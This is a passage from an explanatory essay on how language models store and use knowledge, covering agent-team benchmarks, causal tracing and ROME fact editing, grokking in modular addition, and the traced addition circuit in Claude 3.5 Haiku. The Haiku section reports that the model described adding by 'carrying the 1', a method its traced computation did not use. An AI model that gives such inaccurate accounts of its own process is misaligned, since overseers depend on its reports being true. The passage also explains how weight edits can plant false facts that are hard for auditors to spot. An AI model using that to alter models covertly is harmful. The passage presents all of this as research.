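The last row shows that the agents could draw the right conclusion once they had all the facts. They failed because they did not share the facts that each agent alone had. Li and colleagues attribute this to a failure to consider what information other agents might have but not yet have mentioned, and report that weaker models agreed on an answer before the hidden facts came out. The instruction to keep each message to one or two sentences may have contributed. Asking GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy on three tasks from about 23 per cent to only 46.7 per cent.

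The scores do not predict how teams will do on ordinary work, because most of the tasks came from GPT-4.1 and the researchers kept only those that misled it when it had part of the information. However, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, found a similar gap with contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. They identified the facts each decision needed, then gave them all to one model or split them among a team, one fact per member. Across eight models, splitting the facts lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points. It fell by another 19.9 points when members had to find their facts in longer documents, for example by finding one worker's payment of $5,012 in the records for a tax calculation.

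Teams can also fail after sharing their information. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided data among up to 100 agents and set them computing tasks, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list. The best of three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 36.9 per cent of the time. On the simplest tasks it scored 88 per cent for partly correct answers but only 62 per cent for correct ones. Liu and colleagues infer that the agents had most of the information but could not combine it. This evidence is indirect, because an agent can sometimes get close to the right answer with data missing. Chu and Shen provide more direct evidence. They gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries, and it looked up the right entry in only 22 of 25 trials. With more room to reason, it got all 25 right.

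### What an inspection of each part misses

Suppose the pilot not flying had opened the booklet at the page for 112,000 pounds. Every number on the page would be correct for that weight, the bugs would match the page and the two airspeed dials would agree. An auditor who tested each item separately would find no fault, although the crew would be preparing to land too slowly. The error would be a mismatch between the page and the weight display. The crew would have a good chance of catching it, because the page shows its weight and they normally post it a few inches below the display. Testing parts separately can also raise false alarms, since a pilot who cannot recall the landing speed may still be safe in a cockpit with correctly set bugs.

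Auditing AI agents one at a time has the same weakness. In HiddenBench, versions of GPT-5 did very well when working alone with all the facts, but in teams they did not do much better than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. Testing the whole team may not be enough either, if the auditor looks only at its answers. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided medical and disaster reports among agents, gave one agent misleading evidence and planted false statements in the information they all shared. The teams answered 64.7 per cent of questions correctly, but identified the misleading agent only 14.3 per cent of the time and scored 43.1 per cent for producing an accurate shared record. Many questions did not depend on the false statements. The researchers then took 100 medical cases that a team had answered correctly while its record still contained false information, and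 asked for a full clinical plan for each. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the correct record.

Checking that every statement in the shared record is true would not be enough either. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave a model notes from a discussion that listed each fact with the names of the agents that held it. The model gave extra weight to facts with many names, even though they had many names only because the researchers had given those facts to every agent. In a standard hidden-profile task, removing the names but keeping the same facts raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points, depending on the model.

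An auditor of such a team therefore needs a record of which facts each agent started with and what it told the others. The auditor can give all the facts to one agent to see whether the task is solvable, then divide them again to see how much worse the team does. The auditor can then withhold or alter one message and see whether the decision changes. When the agents write to one another in ordinary language, this can be done without looking inside any network.

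## Where a language model keeps a fact

A language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" must have kept something from its training that makes "Paris" more likely than "Rome". An auditor can read the messages that AI agents send one another, but a model's weights are only billions of unlabelled numbers. Since 2022 researchers have tried to find which of these numbers hold a given fact, and have changed some of them to make a model give a different answer. Their results also test Martin Davies's strict definition of tacit knowledge, which requires a single inner cause behind a whole pattern of behaviour.

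### Finding the tower

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts with an intervention that they call causal tracing. Their own example was the Space Needle in Seattle. For the Eiffel Tower it would go like this:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record all its activations. "Paris" gets a high probability.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the numbers for "Eiffel Tower" before they enter the first layer. The model loses information about which building the sentence concerns, and the probability of "Paris" falls.
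3. Run the noisy version once more, but at one token and one layer put back the activations from step 1. Let the remaining layers carry on from there.
4. Repeat step 3 for every token and layer. The further the probability of "Paris" recovers, the more the activations at that place contribute to the answer.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring activations at the end of the sentence, just before the prediction, also had a strong effect, as expected, because the answer must be present by then. The effect at the name was a surprise. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so when the model processes "Tower" it has no access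 to the words "is in the city of". The processing at that point therefore cannot be a response to a question about location, and is more likely a general recall of what the model has learned about the tower.

Each layer of a transformer applies attention and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Restoring the MLPs' contributions at the last token of the name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention's. When the researchers restored the activations in a low layer but held the later MLPs at their noisy values, the restoration lost its effect. They concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the sentence.

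### Moving it to Rome

To test this conclusion, Meng and colleagues tried to change single facts by editing the weights of one MLP. They treated part of the MLP as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The MLP's first grid of weights turns a token's list of numbers into a new list, the key. Its second grid, W, multiplies the key to produce the value, which the model adds to the token's list.

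A single grid can hold many such pairs. Suppose keys have two numbers and values have three, which stand for Paris, Berlin and Rome. The Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 0) and the value (1, 0, 0), and the Brandenburg Gate has the key (0, 1) and the value (0, 1, 0). Multiplying a grid by a key adds up the grid's columns, each weighted by the matching number in the key, so a grid with the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) returns the right value for both. To change the tower's location to Rome, an editor adds (−1, 0, 1) to the first column. The gate's value stays the same. But if the Louvre's key were (0.9, 0.1), the edit would also change its value from mostly Paris to mostly Rome.

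Real keys overlap a great deal, so the researchers' method, rank-one model editing or ROME, looks for the change that disturbs other pairs least:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here k\* is the tower's key, v\* is its new value, and Ŵ is the edited grid. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. C records how keys overlap in ordinary text, and the researchers estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. Λ is a column that points from the old value to the new one, and the row (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ determines how much each key's value changes. For the tower's key, the added term comes to v\* − Wk\*, so the edited grid returns exactly v\*. C⁻¹ weakens the change in directions that many keys share.

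The researchers find k\* by putting each of 50 short random passages before the name and averaging the keys that the model computes at the name's last token. They search for a v\* that makes "Rome" the likely answer when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the edit doesn't change what the model says the tower is.

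The added term is rank-one, meaning that it is a column multiplied by a row, so all its rows are multiples of the same row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this regularity can reveal which layer someone edited. Without such a method, the edited weights would look much like any others to an auditor.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on a collection of false statements. Each came with paraphrases and with "neighbours", similar subjects for which the old answer should stay. For the Eiffel Tower, the neighbours would be other sights in Paris. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative.

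| Method | New answer to the edited sentence | New answer to paraphrases | Old answer for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same with a limit on the size of the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Further training changed the fact but also corrupted many neighbouring facts. Limiting the size of the change protected more of them, but the new fact then often failed to carry over to paraphrases. ROME did well on both counts. After it changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The model still wrote that another physicist, Robert Millikan, worked in astronomy, the same mistake it had made before the edit.

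### Edits that work in the wrong place

The success of these edits seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model keeps its facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, but tracing placed many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at a given layer should work better for the facts that tracing places there.

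A stronger tracing effect did not mean a more successful edit. At layer 6 the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

These figures partly reflect the fact that ROME works well at almost every layer. Its average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5 per cent on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 points. Their experiments used short English prompts and two models that are small by current standards.

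An edit can work even at a layer that doesn't store the fact, because each layer adds to a running total. Similarly, someone could change what a shop's till charges by adding a line of code that alters the total just before the receipt prints, leaving the tax rate stored where it was. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what the model gathers in other layers. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could hold any fact.

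Tracing therefore indicates where the running model carries information about the tower, whereas editing indicates where a change can alter the model's output about it. Tracing still helped Meng and colleagues discover that the name's last token is important, and edits work better there than at other tokens. Neither method has identified one set of weights as the only place where GPT-J keeps the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

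### What an edit leaves behind

A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also conclude that it was in Italy and that Paris had lost a landmark. Editing the tower's location in a language model often leaves such related facts unchanged. Meng and colleagues report that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Ordinary training can have the same one-sided result, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. A model that learns "A is B" in training may fail to learn "B is A".

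In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) cite two sets of tests, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, in which models recall edited facts but fail to use them to answer questions that need more than one step. They looked for the cause in facts that models learn by further training. They used six models with one to eight billion weights, including the Llama 3.1 8B that Taalas built into its chip, and facts from biomedical and academic databases that the models barely knew beforehand. For example, a model learned that the embryo expresses the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. To test it, the researchers asked which drug targets the proteins that the embryo expresses.

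The models memorised at least 97 per cent of the single facts but answered only 5 to 18 per cent of these chained questions correctly. They correctly answered 77 to 98 per cent of questions about what two things have in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs. But a model can answer such a question without combining facts, because each of the single questions behind it has the same answer.

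Dai and colleagues tested whether the missing information was somewhere in the model by taking the activations for the entity in the question at one layer and inserting them at another. These activations came from the model's own attempt at the same question, so they added no new information. In a Qwen model with three billion weights, accuracy on the biomedical chains rose from 11.4 to 54.2 per cent. Inserting activations from an unrelated fact raised it to only 18.4 per cent, and asking the model to reason step by step raised it to 28.8. The 54.2 figure is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best pair of layers by checking the answers. The most useful activations came from early or late layers and worked when inserted in the middle layers, where the model apparently links the facts in a chain.

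In about four cases in ten, the model held the information where the rest of the computation could not use it. This is similar to Steiner's example of a visual signal that only the next stage can use. Under the definition of explicit representation used for the tills, an item must be available as a premise, and these activations were not available until someone moved them. A question about a single fact would not have revealed the problem. Dai and colleagues also trained models to make an entity's activations in a middle layer resemble those in a later one. This nearly doubled accuracy on chains in two Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth in two Llama models, so part of the failure comes from the way models usually learn new facts.

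### How many jobs does a neuron have?

A fact would be easier to find in a network if each unit, or neuron, stood for one thing. In a distributed representation, each unit helps represent many things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, traces this idea to Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986.

A network can represent more contents than it has units, which researchers call superposition. For example, two units can represent Paris as the activations (1, 0), Berlin as (−0.5, 0.87) and Rome as (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. To measure how strongly a city is present, we multiply each number in its pattern by the matching current activation and add the results, counting negative totals as zero.

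| What is active | Activations | Paris | Berlin | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris and Berlin | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One city on its own comes through perfectly, two at once each come through at half strength, and three cancel out. The scheme works if the network rarely needs several of them at once. With thousands of units, there is room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another. But *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular essay on the subject, explains that packing in more contents produces more noise.

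Superposition would explain why some neurons seem to have several unrelated functions. One neuron in a small language model, for example, responds to both academic citations and Korean text. Many researchers therefore stopped trying to interpret neurons one by one and instead trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent a model's activations as combinations of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

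Researchers may have stopped using neurons as a unit of analysis too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from a sparse autoencoder. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. When a model was asked for the capital of the state that contains a given city, small groups of neurons handled single steps, such as going from the city to the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

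These findings challenge only the part of distributed representation that says each neuron takes part in many contents. A single content may still need many neurons. The tower's location could depend on a neuron for landmarks, another for French names and hundreds more, none of which means "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Still, if many neurons have functions that people can identify, the practical gain will be large. Meng and colleagues describe a key in an MLP as a list of neuron activations, so someone with a catalogue of the neurons' functions could partly read the tower's key. Researchers would have to compile that catalogue by experiment, but an auditor could then use it without repeating their work.

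### One cause behind many sentences

Philosophers faced a similar problem with human speakers. Noam Chomsky held that people tacitly know the grammar of their language, although they cannot state it. In 1970 W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules a speaker follows when several sets of rules fit everything the speaker says. None of these sets is written in the speaker's head for an investigator to read.

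Davies answered this question in 1990 by placing tacit knowledge between explicitly representing a rule and merely conforming to it. We can illustrate the difference by adding a third shop till to the two from the introduction. The third till sends every price through a single routine that divides it by five and adds the result to the price, but it has no line that gives the rate.

| Till | How it adds the tax | Effect of damaging one part | Davies's classification |
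|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reads the rate from a file | All prices change | Explicit representation |
| Third | Uses one routine for every sale | All prices change | Tacit knowledge |
| Second | Divides by five in forty separate places | Some prices change | Mere conformity |

Customers cannot tell these tills apart, but an engineer can, by changing one part and checking which prices change with it. Davies answers Quine in the same way, by arguing that a system follows one rule rather than another if its inner causes group the cases as that rule does. This test cannot distinguish "divide by five and add" from "multiply by 1.2", because both put one cause behind every sale. To decide between them, the engineer would have to examine the steps within the routine. Davies's sense of "tacit" is also narrower than the introduction's, under which the second till has tacit knowledge too.

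The philosopher Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out Davies's three conditions for tacit knowledge:

- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs have meanings, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower and the word "Paris" do.
- Causal systematicity: where several steps from input to output share a pattern, a single mechanism "operates as a causal common factor" behind them all.
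- Syntactic structure: inputs of the same kind share some property of form, which leads the system to process them in the same way. "Syntactic" here has nothing to do with grammar.

Davies thought networks with distributed representations fail the third condition. In such a network, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no property, nothing ensures that they trigger the same mechanism, so the network also fails the second condition.

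One critic objected in 1998 that this reasoning puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. A look-up table has a separate row for each input, and changing one row leaves the others as they were. A network uses the same weights for different inputs, so it seems not to belong in that class. The critic proposed revising Davies's condition to separate the two. But shared weights are not enough to meet Davies's original condition, which requires a common cause specific to the cases the rule covers. Weights that take part in everything the model does are not evidence that it treats sentences about the tower as a group.

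Budding replies to Davies by weakening the third condition. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Budding argues that similar inputs can therefore lead to the same mechanism without sharing an identical property. The argument could be simpler for sentences that use the same word. A transformer starts with the same list for "coffee" wherever the word occurs, apart from an adjustment for its position, and only later layers mix in the context. That starting list comes close to being the identical property that Davies wanted. Budding's weaker condition matters most for sentences that mean the same thing in different words.

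### Does the editing evidence bear this weight?

For the second condition, Budding relies on the editing experiments. If a single cause lies behind all of a model's answers about where the Eiffel Tower is, editing that cause should change the answer however the question is worded, and should not change answers about the Brandenburg Gate. ROME's results fit this pattern fairly well, and Budding calls them "compelling preliminary evidence" that some models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. Budding also notes that the scores are below 100 per cent, that one fact may be spread over several layers, and that, as Hase and colleagues found, tracing may not locate the right cause.

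The last of these concerns is more serious than Budding allows. ROME computes one key for the tower and attaches a new value to it, so the researchers themselves built the edited model's common cause for "Rome". Before the edit, the model may have produced "Paris" through a single mechanism, or through a dozen parallel ones that the edit now overrides. Similarly, the shop till with the extra line before the receipt charges a new price on every sale, whether one routine or forty separate divisions had worked out the tax.

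The edits provide limited evidence about the third condition. An edit can carry over to paraphrases only if different sentences about the tower produce similar keys at the edited layer, which is the kind of shared property that Budding describes. But Hase and colleagues note that the paraphrases in this test always keep the exact wording of the subject. The test therefore shows that the model responds alike to "Eiffel Tower" in different sentences, but not how it would respond to "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair", for which the idea of nearby patterns would be needed.

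By contrast, an edit that changes a fact but not what the model says about its consequences does little to weaken Budding's case. Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, unlike a belief, doesn't have to be available for every purpose. A speaker can use a rule of grammar to build sentences but not for anything else. If a model has a common cause that leads only from the tower to its city, it can tacitly know the rule linking them without being able to get from the city to the tower or work out the country. These failures do count against saying that the model explicitly represents the fact in its weights.

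A better test of the second condition would remove a mechanism instead of adding one. Researchers would disable a candidate part of an unedited model and ask in many different ways where the tower is, sometimes without naming it. If all these answers became wrong while answers about other sights stayed right, the model would have the kind of common cause that Davies requires. The neuron research makes this test more practical because it identifies parts much smaller than a layer that researchers could disable. For now, the editing evidence makes Davies's kind of tacit knowledge plausible in language models but does not establish it. That evidence also concerns only facts, while weights can hold procedures too, such as a method of adding numbers.

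### Stored items and learned transitions

In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, the philosopher Shea (2021) distinguishes two ways a system can keep what it has learned. An ordinary trained network keeps it in its dispositions to go from one state to another, such as producing one output for one range of inputs and a different output for another range. All these transitions depend on the same weights, so training the network on something new can destroy what it learned before.

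Other systems add a store of separate items. A program that learns a video game may record each screen together with the reward that followed. When a new screen appears, the program finds similar ones in the store and averages their rewards, giving more weight to closer matches. If one stored screen led to a reward of 10 and another to 4, and the first counts three times as much, the estimated reward is (3 × 10 + 4) / 4 = 8.5. Each new record takes up more space and leaves the old ones unchanged, but the program then has more to search through.

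Shea connects this difference with a difference in the kind of computation a system performs. He calls a network's step from a picture of a train to the label "train" content-specific, because it is right only because of what that picture and that label mean. Non-content-specific computations work the same way whatever the content. Examples are calculating the similarity between two screens and inferring "Abe flies" from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow", an inference that would be just as good for swallows. A system can have a store of items without using general procedures on them, or have general procedures without a store, but the two work especially well together.

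By Shea's distinction, GPT-J holds the tower's location in a transition, although the terms "key" and "value" make an MLP sound like a store of items. All the grid's key-value pairs are superimposed in the same weights, so the tower has no separate row. The fact consists in the grid's tendency to turn one particular key into one particular value.

This helps to explain the failures that followed editing and further training. A transition runs in one direction, so a model that can go from the tower to Paris may not be able to go from Paris to the tower. The transition also starts only from the right state at the right point in the computation. To answer the question about the embryo and the drug, a model has to arrive at IGFBP3 before it reaches the layers that lead from IGFBP3 to mecasermin. If it arrives too late, it cannot take the second step, although it would answer correctly if someone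 asked about IGFBP3 directly. By contrast, a general search procedure can find the line "Eiffel Tower: Paris" in a file from either the tower or the city, and an editor can change "Paris" to "Rome" in that line without changing where the file places the Louvre.

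## How neural networks add, and how a language model says it adds

The weights of a network can hold a method as well as facts. A network that has learned a method for adding can work out sums that were not in its training data, which it could not do if it had only memorised a table. Researchers have watched small networks go from memorising to using a method during training, and have worked out the method. Those networks could only produce sums, so nobody could ask them how they added. A language model can also explain how it adds, but its explanation may not match what happens inside it.

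### A network that adds by turning a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where the count goes back to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained it over and over on the same 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

The network soon gave the right answer for every training pair but did badly on new pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

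The trained network represents numbers as angles, as a clock face does. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn of 360 plus 60. The remaining 60 degrees correspond to 2, the time five hours after nine o'clock.

To store an angle, the network uses its cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on a circle. It can then add two angles x and y by multiplying and adding these numbers:

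cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 o'clock, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5 o'clock, they are −0.87 and 0.5. The first line gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

To add a and b modulo 113, the network goes through these steps:

1. It turns each number into the cosine and sine of an angle, wa or wb. Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, determines how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.
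2. The attention step and the MLP combine these values to produce the cosine and sine of w(a + b).
3. For every possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does the same at several frequencies, adds up the scores and gives the answer with the highest total.

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, which is almost one full turn. But at frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, that answer totals 1.4, while the right answer totals 5.

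### Taking the method apart

Nobody had taught the network trigonometry, so Nanda and colleagues had to show that this description matched the network's internal computation, not just its answers. They found that a formula with a single frequency accounted for most of the behaviour of each of 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP. When they replaced those neurons' activations with the values from the formulas, the network's accuracy did not change.

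They then removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, a number that rises as predictions get worse. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had made the predictions slightly worse. The five frequencies correspond to ten patterns of MLP activations, one for each cosine and sine. Without those ten patterns, the loss was 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

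Testing for Davies's "causal common factor" requires this sort of removal. The same ten patterns underlie the network's sums in general, so there is good evidence that the network has tacit knowledge in Davies's strict sense. Its knowledge is also procedural, since the network contains no statement of the trigonometric identities. It does compute a representation of the particular sum, the cosine and sine of w(a + b), and its last step uses that representation to choose an answer. An outsider could not read the representation until the researchers had worked out the code.

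The researchers also examined earlier stages of training by measuring how well the network performed with only the five frequencies, and how badly it performed on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs without using the frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the rotation method developed, although accuracy on new pairs hardly improved. Accuracy on them jumped over the next few thousand passes, as the memorised answers faded. Training included weight decay, a penalty that pushes the weights towards zero, and the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising does.

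An examiner who tested the network after 9,000 passes would therefore have concluded that it had only memorised, although much of the method was already in its weights. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme example in networks of a simpler kind, trained on data with so many wrong answers that they never learned to add and got only 0.40 per cent of sums right. The researchers extracted the timing of the waves in these networks' weights and used it to build idealised networks, which got 95.8 per cent right. Some of the improvement came from the clean wave shapes the researchers supplied, but the timing came from the original networks.

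Beckmann and Queloz take grokking as a sign of what they call principled understanding, in which a model stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact mechanism that connects them. They distinguish this from having a concept and from knowing separate facts about the world. The rotation method connects all the sums and lets the network answer new ones. But the network can apply the method only to pairs of numbers below 113, so calling this "understanding" overstates what it can do. Beckmann and Queloz stress that language models contain such mechanisms alongside cruder ones.

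### One method or two?

Two networks can produce the same sums by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, which can multiply values that come from the two numbers. In others, the researchers fixed the attention so that it could only average those values. The identities for cos(x + y) and sin(x + y) require multiplication, so the networks with fixed attention had to use another method.

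| Step in adding 9 and 5 | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Place the numbers on a circle | Points at 270° and 150° | Points at 270° and 150° |
| Combine them | Multiply their coordinates to get the point at 420°, which is the same as 60° | Take the point midway between them, which lies inside the circle at 210° |
| Find the answer | 60° is 2 | Double the angle to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, so the answer is 2 |

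All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The midpoint for 1 and 1 is at 30 degrees, directly opposite the one for 9 and 5, and doubling 30 degrees also gives 60. Each possible sum has a pair of opposite slices of the circle, which gives the pizza algorithm its name. The network can double the angle using sums and absolute values, without multiplying its inputs. Zhong and colleagues checked that it did so by running through all the inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later explained that the MLP doubles the angle by using its neurons to approximate an integral, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve.

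The pizza algorithm, unlike the clock algorithm, has trouble adding numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Near the centre, the slices are too narrow to tell apart. The pizza's score is therefore the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle.

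Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify a network's method. In a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Using several circles made up for the weak point, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

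McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these two methods are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but each frequency still narrows down the answer. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are close together on the circle, so that frequency picks out a loose group of candidates. The right answer is the only number in all the groups. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar process at the level of neurons, a majority vote in which each neuron is biased but the biases cancel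 out.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compares 703 networks of four designs. The networks with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention had nearly the same internal patterns. Even one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks had a first layer that arranged pairs of numbers in a disc, as the pizza does. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. Networks of another design, which gave each number its own input weights, kept the two angles separate, and their scores did not depend on the difference between the numbers.

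*Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) shows that the output of some networks still fits the clock formula. It applied Zhong and colleagues' measure of whether a network's score for the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers being added. A value near 1 means that the score does not depend on the difference. Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network, and every network in the new work had a value between 0.976 and 0.990. These networks appear to have separate input weights for the two numbers. If so, the result agrees with what Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found for that design.

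Whether these networks share one method of addition depends on how detailed the description is. They all place numbers on circles at several frequencies and combine the evidence, so a theorist studying what they have in common can reasonably say they use one method. Predicting where a particular network is likely to fail requires more detail, because numbers nearly opposite each other on a circle are a risk for a network that averages them but not for one that keeps them separate.

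### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A language model learns to add from the sums that appear in ordinary text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for its MLPs with 30 million features, most of them inactive at any moment. Using a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they traced which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer. Because the substitute is imperfect, they treated the traces as hypotheses and tested them by changing features in the real model. They found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

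When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the computation divides into two paths:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The last-digit path works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, which many people also use. But people who add on paper do not usually estimate the total at the same time, and nothing in the trace corresponds to carrying a 1.

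The last-digit feature is also active outside arithmetic problems, for instance when Haiku predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The new final digit, 8, is the last digit of 9 + 9, which is good evidence that the feature does the adding.

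### A false report or a textbook answer?

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku for the sum in one word. When it answered 95, they asked how it got that. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The researchers traced the one-word answer in this conversation too and found the same two paths as before. They conclude that the model can add but lacks "metacognitive" insight into how it does so. In their view, it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through a separate process, the adjustment of its weights.

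However, "How did you get that?" could be a question about what happened in the model or a request for a method that shows why 95 is right. A teacher who recalls the answer at once might still take a pupil through the columns, and nobody would accuse the teacher of lying. Haiku's reply is correct and helpful if the user wanted a method, and its last-digit step resembles part of what the model did.

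The reply is false as an account of what the model did. It describes, in the first person and the past tense, a carrying step for which the researchers found no evidence. Their method misses a good deal, so they can't rule out that step, but the paths they did find are enough to produce the answer. On the charitable reading, Haiku did not give the user a wrong answer. Even so, the reply is not good evidence about the mechanism, because a model that added in some other way could have produced the same words.

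A more precise question would remove the ambiguity but might not produce a better answer. MYCIN's replies to WHY were reliable because the program took them from a record of the rules it was using. Nothing in the trace of Haiku's sum suggests a similar record that the model could use to explain itself later. Researchers could test whether the explanation depends on the method by suppressing the estimating path, letting the model reach its answer some other way, and seeing whether its explanation changed. If Haiku still described carrying the 1, the explanation would not depend on how it had added. Anthropic writes in a post about the two papers that conversation can reveal only part of how a model works, just as people don't know every detail of how their own brains work.

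### Reasoning that the model writes down first

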